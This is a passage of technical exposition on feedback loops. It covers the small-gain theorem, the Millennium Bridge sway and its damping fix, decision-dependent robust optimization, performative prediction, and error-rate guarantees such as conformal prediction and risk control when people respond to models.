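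The reasoning needs one bound that holds whatever the neighbor does. Suppose B's siren has to recharge and can't sound more than 100 times a day. Then A sounds at most 51 times, so B sounds at most 41.8 times, so A sounds at most 21.9 times. Repeating these steps lowers the bounds toward 2.5 for A and 3 for B. A fixed contract written for the worst case of 100 would only guarantee that A sounds at most 51 times.

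This works because the loop gain is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. If A's factor were 2 and B's were 0.5, the gain would be 1. The starting bound of 100 would then give 201 for A and 101.5 for B, both worse than the starting bound. The *small-gain theorem* of classical control theory sets the same condition for the sizes of signals. A loop of stable components is stable if the gain around it is less than 1.

*Controller synthesis for interconnected systems using parametric assume-guarantee contracts* (Al Khatib and Zamani, 2020) gives a version for any number of components. If the sequence of bounds converges from every starting point and the guarantees vary continuously with their parameters, the connected system satisfies the guarantees at the limit. The parameters need not measure signal size. Kim and colleagues' theorem also covers some temporal-logic conditions, including ones that require an event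 to keep recurring. They used it to certify that two connected freeway segments have intermittent congestion.

Saoud and colleagues instead break the circle using time. In their terms, a component *strongly* satisfies its contract if it keeps its guarantee for at least a short while after its assumption last held. If neither alarm can exceed its limit until a moment after the other has, neither can be the first to do so. This justifies circular reasoning about fixed contracts, but each alarm's limit must also be low enough to satisfy the other's assumption. With factors of 0.5 and 0.8, limits of 2.5 and 3 are compatible. With factors of 2 and 0.5, A's limit would have to be at least 3 greater than itself, which is impossible, so no pair of limits works. The gain condition therefore still determines whether suitable contracts exist.

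One of the components can be an environment of people. No manufacturer guarantees how people respond, so the designer has to measure it. The engineers of a London footbridge measured it in the summer of 2000, after an assumption about pedestrians had failed in public.

### What engineers assumed about people on the Millennium Bridge

The Millennium Bridge is a shallow suspension footbridge, 333 meters long, across the Thames. The engineering firm Arup designed it with the architects Foster and Partners and the sculptor Anthony Caro.

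People push a bridge slightly to the left and right as they walk. Belykh, Bocian and colleagues (2021), in *Emergence of the London Millennium Bridge instability without synchronisation*, explain why bridge engineers paid little attention to this before 2000. In normal walking, the sideways force is about a tenth of the vertical force, and engineers assumed its effect on a bridge would be negligible if people were not walking in step.

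The bridge opened on 10 June 2000. Up to 100,000 people crossed it that day, with as many as 2,000 on it at once, according to Ingenia's *Stabilising the London Millennium Bridge*, an article by two Arup engineers. Whenever the bridge was crowded, it swayed from side to side, and the swaying died down when people left or stopped walking. When the swaying was worst, many pedestrians had trouble walking and held on to the balustrades, which kept the movement from growing further. The vertical movement stayed within the range the designers had predicted. The bridge closed on 12 June.

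Other bridges had swayed this way before. The Auckland Harbour Bridge, a conventional road bridge, did so under a crowd of demonstrators in 1975, and Belykh and colleagues count at least 30 bridges that have moved like this. Few bridge engineers knew about these cases, and none of the published descriptions gave the force that pedestrians exerted, so designers could not calculate the effect.

### The measured response and the critical number of walkers

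Arup arranged laboratory tests in which people walked on moving surfaces at Imperial College and Southampton University. It also put crowds on the closed bridge, starting with 100 people in July 2000, and used accelerometers to record the deck's movement. The engineers calculated the walkers' sideways force from these records and found that it followed a simple law:

F = K × V,

where F is the average sideways force from one walker, V is the sideways velocity of the deck, and K is a constant. On a deck that isn't moving, V is zero and so is F. The old assumption was therefore reasonable for solid ground, and the bridge made it false by moving.

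The force acts in the direction the deck is already moving, so it adds energy to the sway, while the bridge's damping removes energy. *Ingenia* describes the walkers as "negative dampers" because each one cancels part of that damping. A critical number of walkers cancels all of it.

Low and Burnton, in *Footbridge Design for Synchronous Lateral Excitation*, give the formula for that number:

N = 4πcfM / (μk).

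- c is the damping, as a fraction of *critical damping*, the level at which a structure pushed to one side would return to rest without swinging.
- f is the natural frequency of the sideways sway, in cycles per second (Hz).
- M is the *modal mass*, the effective mass that takes part in the sway.
- μ allows for the position of the walkers, since those near the supports feel less movement. It is 0.5 if people are evenly spread along a span that sways in the shape of a sine wave.
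- k is the constant in the force law, for which Low and Burnton propose 300 newton-seconds per meter.

The numerator is the bridge's damping coefficient, the damping force per unit of velocity. Each walker cancels μk of it on average, so dividing the coefficient by μk gives the number of walkers needed to cancel all of it.

Belykh and colleagues simulated one sideways motion of the bridge with a mass of 113,000 kilograms, a damping coefficient of 29,251 newton-seconds per meter and a frequency of about 1.035 Hz. These values imply a damping of about 2% of critical. Putting them into Low and Burnton's formula gives

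N = (4π × 0.0199 × 1.035 × 113,000) / (0.5 × 300) ≈ 195.

With n people walking, the remaining damping is the original amount times (1 − n/195). A small, steady push at the natural frequency therefore produces 1/(1 − n/195) times as much sway as on an empty bridge, which is the loop-gain formula with g = n/195.

| Walkers | Loop gain | Sway compared with an empty bridge |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.26 | 1.3 times |
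| 98 | 0.5 | 2 times |
| 176 | 0.9 | 10 times |
| 195 | 1 | no limit under the linear law |

An inspector who watched 50 people cross would have seen almost nothing unusual. *Ingenia* warns that a bridge's good record with smaller crowds does not show how it will behave at the critical number. The critical number depends heavily on the damping. Low and Burnton cite a test on a new steel footbridge that found damping of only 0.4% of critical. At that level, about 39 walkers would be enough to make the simulated bridge unstable.

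The critical number of walkers does not depend on how much the bridge is already swaying, because doubling the sway quadruples both the energy the walkers put in and the energy the damping removes. In the tests, a crowd above the critical number did not always start the bridge swaying immediately, as if some small movement had to come first. Low and Burnton advise designers to assume that something, such as wind, will cause that movement.

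### Changing the bridge instead of the walkers

Arup saw two solutions other than severely restricting the number of people on the bridge. The first was to stiffen the bridge so that its natural frequencies were above about 1.3 Hz, which it considered too fast for walkers to excite. The slowest sideways motion of the central span had a frequency of 0.49 Hz, which would have had to rise almost threefold. Because frequency grows only with the square root of stiffness, the bridge would have needed to be at least nine times as stiff, and more than ten times once the engineers allowed for the weight of the extra structure.

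Arup chose to add damping. It designed for two people per square meter over the whole bridge, compared with a peak of 1.3 to 1.5 on opening day. This was cautious, because above about 1.8 people per square meter the crowd is too tightly packed to walk normally and its sideways force drops. The slowest motion needed damping of more than 20% of critical. The design used 37 viscous dampers, which resist movement by forcing fluid through a narrow opening, and tuned masses against vertical vibration. *The London Millennium Footbridge* (Dallard, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2001) reports that a trial installation of a few dampers performed as the calculations predicted. Belykh and colleagues state that the full set cured the problem.

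The new guarantee still depends on the crowd not exceeding the design density, but it doesn't require anyone to walk differently. Other bridges rely on limiting the crowd. After the Clifton Suspension Bridge in Bristol swayed under people returning from a balloon festival, the trust that runs it began closing the bridge at peak times during the festival.

### Whether the walkers fell into step

Arup thought people found it more comfortable to walk in time with a swaying deck, so their steps would match the bridge's natural frequency and make it sway more. This explanation became popular, partly because it resembles well-known mathematical models of how fireflies or clocks synchronize.

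Four days after the opening, the physicist Brian Josephson argued in a letter, quoted by Belykh and colleagues, that the swaying came from people's efforts to keep their balance and had little to do with walking in step. He compared it to what happens when several people stand up in a small boat.

Belykh and colleagues support this view with a mechanism that doesn't require coordination between walkers. When two people's steps mirror each other on solid ground, their sideways pushes cancel. But if the bridge moves left while their feet are down, one person's leg leans further from vertical and pushes harder sideways, while the other's straightens and pushes less. The difference is a net force in the direction of the movement. On average over many steps, each walker reduces the bridge's damping.

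They tested the idea in three computer models, adding pedestrians one at a time. In one model, the walkers could not synchronize, and the bridge still became unstable. In another, the walkers had a strong tendency to synchronize but did so only after the swaying began. The most definitive study of a real crowd estimated that only 20% of people walked in time with the bridge, and the Clifton bridge swayed at two frequencies at once, neither of which matched the average walking pace. Synchronized steps therefore look more like a result of the swaying than its cause, although they can make it worse.

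The force law held under either explanation. In Belykh and colleagues' account, the critical number of walkers is the bridge's damping divided by the average damping that one walker removes. Low and Burnton's formula has the same form, where μk is the damping each walker removes. Arup could therefore calculate how much damping to add even if it was wrong about why people pushed as they did.

A designer who uses a single constant k outside the range Arup tested needs either new tests or a theory that explains why it should still apply. Arup measured the force only between 0.48 and 1.03 Hz, and based its upper limit of 1.3 Hz on how fast people walk. Belykh and colleagues warn that walkers can reduce damping at any bridge frequency, and that a strategy of avoiding certain frequencies could be dangerous. They also found combinations of walking pace and bridge frequency at which walkers steady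 the bridge, so a single k summarizes varied behavior.

### Uncertainty that depends on the decision

Arup measured the response first and then chose the dampers. *Robust optimization* can include the response in the calculation that selects a design. The method looks for the decision whose worst-case outcome is best over an *uncertainty set*, which contains every condition the designer considers possible. This set is normally fixed in advance, but a *decision-dependent* uncertainty set, written U(x), varies with the decision x.

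*Optimization under Decision-Dependent Uncertainty* (Nohadani and Sharma, 2016) illustrates this with a small network of roads between points A and B, whose distances can be read as minutes of driving. Any road may take up to 50% longer than usual, but the total delay is limited. Either one road has its full delay, or several have fractions of theirs that add up to one. The planner can improve a single road, which reduces its maximum delay from 50% to 10%.

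| Route | Improvement | Usual time | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| A–C–B | none | 95 | 127 |
| A–E–F–G–H–B | none | 97.4 | 110.15 |
| A–E–C–B | road C–B | 95.3 | 108.1 |

The first route is fastest under normal travel times, but its road from C to B, which normally takes 64 minutes, could take 96. A planner who treats the uncertainty as fixed would choose the long route through F, G and H. A planner who can also change the uncertainty would improve the road from C to B and use the third route. That route's worst case occurs when the road from C to B takes 10% longer and the remaining delay falls on the road from E to C, which then takes 22.4 minutes instead of 16.

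In general, Nohadani and Sharma write the set as

U(x) = {ξ : Dξ ≤ d + Δx},

where ξ stands for the uncertain quantities, D and d define the limits on them, and the matrix Δ determines how far the decision moves those limits. If Δ is zero, the decision has no influence and the set is fixed. Δ therefore plays the part of a response bound. Its entries can be positive or negative, so a decision can increase the uncertainty as well as reduce it.

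Zhang and Feng (2020), in *A Unified Framework for Adjustable Robust Optimization with Endogenous Uncertainty*, distinguish this kind of influence from two others. A company changes the demand for its product when it changes the price. It also determines whether there will be any demand at all when it decides whether to launch the product, and it can affect when it learns the demand by specifying in a contract when customers must order. Only the price change alters the shape or size of the uncertainty set, as in the road example, since learning about demand earlier doesn't change how customers behave.

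This flexibility makes the calculation much harder. A robust linear problem is tractable, even when it is large, if its uncertainty set is fixed and defined by linear limits. Nohadani and Sharma prove that the problem becomes NP-complete when such a set depends on the decision, so no known algorithm solves every case efficiently. Their proof encodes a standard logic puzzle, in which many variables must each be set to true or false so that every clause in a list is satisfied. The decision x represents these choices, and the worst case over the uncertainty set is good enough only if they solve the puzzle.

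These problems are easier to solve when the decisions that affect the uncertainty are yes-or-no choices, such as whether to improve a road. Nohadani and Sharma convert such problems into mixed-integer programs that standard software can handle. They also find more compact versions for sets in which each decision lowers the upper limit on one uncertain quantity. They do not provide a conversion for continuous decisions, such as how much to spend on each road. Zhang and Feng handle problems with several stages by restricting later decisions to simple rules, which makes the calculation tractable but the answer only approximate.

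All these methods take Δ as given. Nohadani and Sharma suggest estimating it from data or from knowledge of the application. A road planner may have records of similar improvements, and Arup could close its bridge and hire a crowd to measure the response. The designer of a new product may have no data on how users adapt to it until after deployment.

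## Predictions that change what they predict

When people change their behavior in response to a predictive model, its developer usually retrains it on the new data, but the retrained model may change their behavior again. In *Performative Prediction* (2020), Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues worked out when this cycle converges.

Statistical guarantees normally assume that future data will come from the same distribution as the training data. A bank's credit model can make that assumption false. If the model predicts that an applicant is likely to default, the bank charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely.

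To include this effect, Perdomo and colleagues use a *distribution map* D. If θ stands for the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, then D(θ) is the distribution of data that arises once that model is in use. The model's *performative risk* is its average loss on those data:

PR(θ) = E[ℓ(z; θ)], with z drawn from D(θ).

Here z is one data point, such as an applicant's record and whether they repaid, and the loss ℓ measures the model's error on it. The parameters θ appear twice because they determine both the forecasts and the data.

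A model is *performatively stable* if no other model better fits the data that the first model's deployment produces. It is *performatively optimal* if no other model has a lower performative risk, which is a model's expected loss on the data that its own deployment would produce.

### A coin that responds to its forecast

Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference with a biased coin. The coin has a visible feature X, which is either 1 or −1, and its probability of heads is

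½ + μX + εθX,

where μ is its built-in bias and ε is the strength of its response to the forecast. The model forecasts ½ + θX, and training chooses the θ with the smallest average squared error.

Let μ and ε both be 0.2. If the forecast had no effect, a coin with X = 1 would land heads 70% of the time, so ordinary learning gives θ = 0.2. Deploying that model raises the share of heads to 74%, and retraining on the new data gives θ = 0.24.

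| Model | θ | Forecast of heads (X = 1) | Actual heads | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary learning | 0.2 | 70% | 74% | 0.1940 |
| Retrained once | 0.24 | 74% | 74.8% | 0.1886 |
| Retrained twice | 0.248 | 74.8% | 74.96% | 0.1877 |
| Stable | 0.25 | 75% | 75% | 0.1875 |
| Optimal | 0.333 | 83.3% | 76.7% | 0.1833 |

The stable model satisfies θ = μ + εθ, which gives θ = μ/(1 − ε) = 0.25. The performative risk, ¼ − 2μθ + (1 − 2ε)θ², is lowest at θ = μ/(1 − 2ε) = 0.333.

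The optimal model's forecast is almost seven points too high, but it makes the coin more lopsided and therefore easier to predict, and this gain outweighs the error. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner distinguish *learning*, which fits a model to current conditions, from *steering*, which moves the data to where the loss is lower. Retraining involves only learning, so if the developer started with the optimal model, the next round would return θ = 0.267, and later rounds would bring it back to 0.25.

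### How weak the response must be

The main assumption in Perdomo and colleagues' theorem is a response bound. A distribution map is *ε-sensitive* if, for any two models θ and θ′,

W₁(D(θ), D(θ′)) ≤ ε‖θ − θ′‖.

The right side is ε times the distance between the two sets of parameters. W₁ is the *earth mover's distance* between the two distributions. If each distribution were a pile of earth, W₁ would be the least work needed to reshape one into the other, where work is the amount of earth moved times the distance. The coin has a sensitivity of 0.2, because raising θ by 0.1 changes 2% of the outcomes.

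The theorem also makes two assumptions about the loss:

- It is *β-smooth*, which means that its slope changes by at most β for each unit of change in the data or the parameters.
- It is *γ-strongly convex*, which means that it curves upward by at least γ everywhere. A large γ makes the loss rise steeply away from the best model, so a small shift in the data cannot move the best model far.

Retraining then converges to a single stable model whenever

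ε < γ/β.

To see why, take two models that are one unit apart. Their data differ by at most ε, so the slopes of the average loss on the two data sets differ by at most εβ. The curvature is at least γ, so the lowest points of the two losses are at most εβ/γ apart. Each round of retraining therefore multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most εβ/γ, so this ratio is an upper limit on the loop gain. For the coin, β and γ are both 2, and the distance to 0.25 falls from 0.05 to 0.01 to 0.002.

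### When retraining never settles

Perdomo and colleagues show that retraining can fail to converge if any one of the assumptions is missing. If the response is stronger than the limit, each correction can be larger than the one before, as with the election forecasts that swung further every week. Even a weak response doesn't guarantee convergence if the loss has no curvature. In one of their examples, the loss is a straight line, so the best model is always at one end of the permitted range, and the slightest response makes retraining jump between the two ends forever.

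A sudden jump in the response can rule out a stable model, just as it ruled out a correct election forecast. Suppose a school gives extra help to students whose forecast chance of graduating is below 50%, and that everyone who gets help graduates and nobody else does. If the model forecasts 0 for everyone, they all get help and graduate, so retraining returns 1. Then nobody gets help or graduates, and retraining returns 0 again. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) points to a less extreme jump in real data from Wisconsin public schools, where the likelihood of graduating changes abruptly at the cutoff for help.

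If the response is strong but continuous, stable models exist under mild conditions, but no algorithm is likely to find them efficiently. In *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction*, Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) prove that once εβ/γ is slightly above 1, finding even an approximately stable model is PPAD-complete, which makes it as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium in a general game. No efficient method is known for either problem. The result holds even for a squared loss and data that shift in proportion to the parameters.

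A developer can lower εβ/γ by adding a penalty on large parameters, which increases γ. But Anagnostides and colleagues warn that the penalty can remove the stable models worth finding.

### Loan applicants who adjust to the model

Perdomo and colleagues tested retraining on a case of *strategic classification*, in which people change their features to get a better result from a model. They used records of 18,357 people, 45% of whom had defaulted, from a public credit-scoring data set. The model used ten features, and applicants could change three of them: how much of their available credit they used, how many credit lines they had open, and how many real estate loans they had.

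The applicants' reactions were simulated. Each applicant weighed a lower predicted risk against the effort of changing a feature, and so changed each of the three features by ε times the model's weight on it. These changes did not affect their actual likelihood of default. The bank then retrained its model on the altered records.

Retraining converged within a few rounds when ε was small and failed to converge when it was large. With the penalty used in the experiments, γ was about 0.054 and β was at least 2, so the theorem required ε to be below about 0.027. Of the values tested, only 0.01 was low enough. The experiments also tested a method that makes one small adjustment per round instead of fully refitting the model. None of the values met the proven condition for that method, yet it also converged when ε was small. A system that violates the proven conditions may therefore still converge.

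The experiment says little about real applicants, because the formula for their behavior was built in, and with it the sensitivity.

### What a stable model can still get wrong

Perdomo and colleagues prove that every stable model is within 2Lε/γ of every optimal one, where L is an upper limit on how quickly the loss changes with the data. This bound can be too loose to be useful. If θ for the coin can range from 0 to 1, L is 2 and the bound is 0.4, while the actual distance is 0.083.

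A small change to the coin makes the stable model the worst one available. If μ is 0, ε is 0.6, and θ can range from −0.5 to 0.5, the convergence condition still holds. Each round of retraining multiplies θ by 0.6, so θ approaches 0. That model forecasts 50% for every coin and is always right about the odds, but its squared error of 0.25 is the highest of any permitted model. With θ = 0.5, the model would forecast heads with certainty when X = 1. Heads would then come up 80% of the time, and the squared error would be 0.20. Perdomo later proved more generally that forecasts can match outcomes on average in every group and at every forecast level while having the highest possible performative risk.

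A stable model can also cause the harm it predicts. Suppose that a group of borrowers defaults 10% of the time at the normal interest rate and 25% at a higher one, and that the bank charges the higher rate whenever its forecast is above 15%. A forecast of 25% is stable, because the bank then charges the higher rate and 25% default. A forecast of 10% is also stable, and better for everyone, but a bank that starts with 25% never sees how the group repays at the normal rate. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable points to echo chambers for this reason.

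Developers can check stability using only data from the deployed model. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste et al., 2026) explains that optimality is much harder to certify, because it depends on how well every other model would perform on the data its own deployment would produce. An optimal model could still do harm, because performative risk counts only prediction errors. For example, a bank that charged borrowers so much that they all defaulted could forecast perfectly.

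### Populations that respond slowly and remember

The distribution map depends only on the current model, so the same model must always produce the same data, regardless of which models came before it or how long it has been in use. Real borrowers may need months to learn what a new model rewards, and they start from the behavior they adopted in response to the last one.

Brown, Hod and Kalemaj (2020), in *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World*, replace the distribution map with a *transition map*, which determines the next data from both the current data and the new model. In their simplest example, the next outcome is

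1 + εd + εθ,

where d is the last outcome and θ is the forecast. Retraining sets each forecast equal to the last outcome, so each new forecast is 1 + 2ε times the one before. (That is, the forecast is first multiplied by 2ε and then increased by 1.)

| ε | First forecast | Second | Third | Fourth | Settles at |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 1 | 1.8 | 2.44 | 2.95 | 5 |
| 0.6 | 1 | 2.2 | 3.64 | 5.37 | no limit |

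The memoryless theorem would allow any ε below 1 here, but with memory the limit is ½. Brown and colleagues' general condition is ε(1 + β/γ) < 1.

Memory also makes a short test misleading. With ε = 0.6, raising the forecast by one unit raises the next outcome by only 0.6. But part of each increase carries over to the next round. If the developer keeps the forecast fixed, the total increase approaches ε/(1 − ε) = 1.5. A developer who measured the response after one round would wrongly conclude that retraining was safe.

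Delay alone causes fewer problems. Brown and colleagues also study a population of several groups, in which the first reacts to the current model, the second to the previous one, and so on. Retraining still converges under the original condition, ε < γ/β, but more slowly. They simulated three such groups with the same credit data. At two of the three response strengths they tried, the model became accurate long before its parameters stopped changing, so steady accuracy did not mean that retraining had converged. At the middle strength, the quickest group received about 2% more favorable predictions than the slowest over the first ten rounds.

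Brown and colleagues acknowledge that there is no clear way to verify in practice that a fixed transition map exists, let alone verify its sensitivity. Their theorem is therefore also a contract, whose guarantee depends on an assumption about how people respond.

Evidence for that assumption may also be biased, because a bank learns whether people repay only if it lends to them. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) shows that retraining only on accepted applicants can undermine convergence to a stable model. A similar problem arises when a company studies its existing users to learn about future ones. *Performative Learning Theory* (Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues, 2026) analyzes a worst case in which the people in the sample behave as predicted while the wider population does the opposite.

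### Stable mixtures of models

Farina and Perdomo found a way to achieve a form of stability no matter how people respond. The developer picks a model at random from a collection each time, instead of deploying a single model. This *mixture* is stable if no single model would have had a lower average loss on the data that the mixture produced.

To build the collection, the developer runs a *no-regret* algorithm, which updates the model each round so that its average loss approaches or beats that of the best fixed model in hindsight. This guarantee holds even if an opponent chooses each round's data after seeing the model, and people who react to a forecast can't be harder to handle than that opponent. After T rounds, a mixture that gives equal weight to all T models is stable to within the average regret, which shrinks toward zero.

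Retraining on all the data collected so far, instead of only the latest round, is one such algorithm when the loss is strongly convex. In the school example, its forecasts are 0, 1, ½, ⅓, ½, ⅖, ½ and so on, which approach ½ instead of alternating between 0 and 1.

This result is weaker than it may seem. In the limit, the school's forecasts are as good as any model's could be, but they match outcomes only on average, like the coin-tossing election forecaster's, and each is off by about half. The definition also compares the mixture with other models on data the mixture produced, even though a different model would have produced different data. Farina and Perdomo extend the result to populations that remember every past model, with the same limitation.

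The method can also require many deployments. A large social media platform might collect hundreds of thousands of data points a day but release a new model only a few dozen times a year. A second paper by Farina and Perdomo (2026), *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments*, reduces the number of deployments to roughly d log(1/δ), where d is the number of parameters and δ is the permitted departure from stability. With the earlier method, the number grew as a power of 1/δ. The new algorithm uses the data from each deployment to rule out much of the remaining space of models, and calculates how often to use each model it tried. They also prove that, when δ is small, no algorithm can do much better in the worst case.

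This might be practical for a credit model with ten parameters, but a model with millions could not feasibly be deployed even once per parameter. The guarantee also requires a convex loss, which large neural networks generally don't have, and Farina and Perdomo give a non-convex example in which no mixture is close to stable.

The same paper connects mixtures to the older theory. If εβ/γ is at most 1, the developer can get a single stable model by averaging the parameters of all the models in the mixture that the algorithm finds. With stronger responses, the developer may have to keep randomizing.

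### Which signals survive retraining

Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, asks what a model ends up predicting after many rounds. He assumes that each outcome is the sum of a part that does not depend on the model, such as the quality of a video, and a part that does, such as the extra clicks it gets from a high ranking. If q is the quality and s the current score, retraining gives a new score of

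aq + bs,

where a is the weight of quality and b is the strength of the feedback.

Hardt's example is a platform where clicks depend 90% on the ranking and 10% on quality, so a = 0.1 and b = 0.9. Suppose a video of quality 1 starts with a score of 5, and a video of quality 2 starts with a score of 1. Each round removes a tenth of the gap between a video's score and its quality. The better video overtakes the other after 16 rounds, and the scores eventually settle at 1 and 2.

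If b is 1 or more, the scores grow without limit. Hardt proves that a large enough penalty on high scores makes all the scores converge. Rescaling the scores to a fixed overall size after each round also makes them converge, however strong the positive feedback, unless the initial scores are exactly the reverse of the stable signal. Both methods recover the ranking by quality but not the original scale.

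The result depends on the feedback being equally strong for every item. Without a penalty, a video with aq = 0.1 and b = 0.9 settles at 0.1/(1 − 0.9) = 1, while a better one with aq = 0.2 and b = 0.5 settles at 0.4. Hardt's analysis, which covers such cases, shows that the scores still converge under suitable conditions, but they may no longer rank the items by quality.

He applies the same reasoning to language models that train partly on text from earlier models. If 10% of each round's data is fresh human text and the rest comes from the latest model, the model's distance from the human distribution shrinks by 10% per round. The distance shrinks much more slowly if all the old data is kept. If the first data set is the same size as each later batch, about half of the initial distance remains after 1,000 rounds. These calculations assume unlimited data in each round, so they leave out the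 sampling errors that can build up when a model trains on its own output.

When the feedback is constant, a developer can also measure it from three successive models. The coin's θ went from 0.2 to 0.24 to 0.248, so the first change was 0.04 and the second was 0.008. The second change divided by the first is 0.2, which is the strength of the response. The developer can then calculate the stable value of 0.25 without further retraining. This method fails if the response changes over time, because the ratio then reflects that change as well as the feedback.

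Recovering the right order is enough for a platform that only ranks videos, but the insurance company's guarantee that at most 0.1% of cases go out wrong requires the number itself to be accurate.

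## Error-rate guarantees that survive feedback

A retrained model can fit the data its own deployment creates and still be wrong more often than the insurance company can accept. Two statistical methods control the error rate directly. *Conformal prediction* replaces a single forecast with a set of possible answers and guarantees the set's *coverage*, the probability that it contains the true answer. *Risk control* adjusts a threshold until a chosen measure of error is below a limit. Both methods normally assume that future cases will resemble past ones. Some recent versions replace that assumption with a response bound, while others drop it and give weaker guarantees.

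### How past cases set the error rate

Suppose an insurer uses a model to estimate the cost of car repairs. The insurer ranks the model's errors on 99 past claims that the model was not trained on, from smallest to largest. If the 90th error is $400, the insurer predicts that the next repair will cost within $400 of the model's estimate.

This range has 90% coverage if the 99 old claims and the new one are *exchangeable*, meaning they were equally likely to arrive in any order. The new claim's error is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100, so it has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90. The argument works even for a poor model, whose larger errors make the range wider. But the 90% is an average over all claims, and coverage may be lower for some types of car.

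Risk control applies similar reasoning to other kinds of error. *Performative Risk Control* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) cites the example of software that marks tumors on medical images and can be set to mark more or fewer pixels. The developer measures how much of each tumor the software misses at each setting, then picks a setting at which the average miss, plus a margin for sampling error, is below the limit.

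Deployment can break the assumption behind both methods. If garages learn that the insurer pays small claims without an inspection, they may start to write different bills, and the 99 old claims would then no longer show how large the errors will be. Mahrous and Di Pietro (2026), in *Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium*, simulated this problem with real credit records and applicants who adjust to the model. Ranges calibrated on the old records were meant to have 90% coverage, but coverage fell well below that as the adjustments grew stronger. The ranges stayed about the same width, so the bank could not have detected the problem from the output.

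### Loosening a threshold in safe steps

Performative Risk Control, Li and colleagues' method, starts with a threshold cautious enough to prevent the error in question, then loosens it in steps. In their main example, a bank automatically accepts applicants whose predicted risk of serious late payment is at most 1 − λ and sends the rest to a human reviewer. The error rate is the share of all applicants whom the bank accepts automatically and who then fall seriously behind. At λ = 1, the reviewer handles essentially everyone, so this rate is zero.

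In each round, the bank collects data under its current threshold and calculates what the error rate on those data would have been at lower thresholds. It then moves to the lowest λ for which

measured error + sampling allowance + τ × (current threshold − λ) ≤ α,

where α is the highest acceptable error rate. The last term on the left allows for the applicants' response. The bank chooses τ, which must be at least as large as the true response bound, the most that the error rate can change because of the applicants' response for each unit of change in the threshold.

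For example, let α be 30%, the sampling allowance 4 percentage points and τ 2. The bank starts at λ = 1 and considers 0.9. If the measured error at 0.9 is 6%, the total is 6 + 4 + 20 = 30%, so 0.9 is the lowest threshold the bank can use in this step. It then collects new data at 0.9, which already include the response to the new threshold, so the allowance for the response resets to zero. If the error is now 12%, the bank has 30 − 12 − 4 = 14 points left for the next step.

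Every threshold along the way is safe for the same reason. Before the applicants react, the true error rate at 0.9 is at most 6 + 4 = 10%, unless the sample was unusually misleading. Their reaction can add at most 20 percentage points, because the threshold moved by 0.1 and the response bound is at most 2. The error rate is therefore at most 30% both before and after the applicants react. To account for the risk of misleading samples, the bank divides its permitted chance of failure among the rounds. If it accepts a 10% chance of failure over at most 100 rounds, it allows 0.1% per round.

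The procedure stops when the next step would be smaller than a preset minimum. The minimum is small enough to ensure that the final error rate is not far below α, so the bank doesn't send many more cases to reviewers than necessary. A larger τ makes the steps smaller and the process longer. If the sample is too small for the precision the bank wants, the procedure stays at λ = 1.

The method relies on conditions that a real bank may not meet. The applicants must finish responding before the bank collects its next sample, and the bank must learn the outcome for everyone in the sample, including people it would normally have rejected. λ = 1 is safe only because the calculation leaves out the reviewer's mistakes. The insurance company's guarantee depends on those mistakes, so sending every case to the reviewers could be its least safe starting point.

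### The test on credit applicants

Li and colleagues tested the method on the same public credit data that Perdomo and colleagues used for retraining. They took a roughly balanced subset, in which about 43% of applicants had fallen seriously behind on payments. In the simulation, an applicant could lower their predicted risk by up to 0.3 if that brought it below the cutoff, without becoming any more likely to pay.

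The limit α was 30%, each round used 2,000 applicants, and the permitted chance of failure was 10%. The final error rate was supposed to be between 21.8% and 30%. Li and colleagues calculated that the response bound was at most 1.38. With τ at 1 or 2, almost every run ended in that range. The failure rate exceeded 10% only when τ fell to somewhere between 0.2 and 0.5, so the calculated bound was probably several times larger than necessary.

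A limit of 30% is not very demanding when only 43% of applicants could have caused an error. A second experiment used the unbalanced data, in which 6.4% of applicants had fallen behind, and gave each of these a random cost between 0 and 1. It limited the average of the worst 10% of losses to 0.25. Because this average depends only on the worst tenth of losses, the response can affect it ten times as strongly. The response bound was 0.205, so τ had to be at least 2.05. The experiment also needed a larger sample, 10,000 per round, because most applicants cost the bank nothing and so provided little information about the worst losses. Every run again ended within the intended limits.

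### Coverage at equilibrium

Li and colleagues' guarantee covers every threshold the bank uses along the way. Mahrous and Di Pietro instead seek a guarantee at *equilibrium*, when retraining has settled on a stable model. They want prediction sets with 90% coverage on the data that this model produces.

Their response bound is

TV(D(f), D(g)) ≤ L × distance(f, g),

where f and g are two models, D(f) and D(g) are the data they produce, and L is the sensitivity. TV is the *total variation distance*, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any single event. "The prediction set contains the true answer" is such an event, so coverage can't change by more than this distance. The earth mover's distance provides no such limit. If every repair bill rose by $1, very little earth would move, but any bill that had been right at the edge of its range would now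 fall outside it.

The *transfer theorem* follows from this bound. Suppose the developer deploys a model at distance ε from the stable one, collects fresh data and calibrates the prediction sets on them. The sets then have at least 90% coverage for the deployed model and at least 90% − Lε at equilibrium, which is 88% when L = 0.5 and ε = 0.04. The developer can therefore use any retraining method that gets close to the stable model and calibrate at the end. In the credit simulation, this approach kept coverage near 90% by widening the ranges when applicants adjusted more.

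Mahrous and Di Pietro use the example of a bank to show what might determine L. The bank lends to everyone whose credit score, between 0 and 1, is above a cutoff. Getting a loan changes a person's chance of default, either because the money helps them or because the debt is a burden. L is the size of that effect multiplied by the highest density of applicants at any score.

Suppose that a loan changes the chance of default by 20 percentage points and that at most 3% of applicants have scores within any interval of width 0.01. Moving the cutoff by 0.01 then changes the decision for at most 3% of applicants. It changes the outcome for a fifth of those, or at most 0.6% of all applicants, so L is 0.006/0.01 = 0.6. If up to 5% of applicants could fall within such an interval, L would be 1.

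Each applicant's chance of default jumps at the cutoff, but the population responds smoothly because only a few applicants are close to it. The value of L depends on the scale of the scores. If the bank scored applicants from 0 to 100 rather than 0 to 1, L would be a hundred times smaller for the same applicants. Comparing L with 1 is therefore meaningful only if we also know how far retraining moves the model for a given change in the data. Multiplying L by that second quantity gives the loop gain.

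### Two populations that the data cannot tell apart

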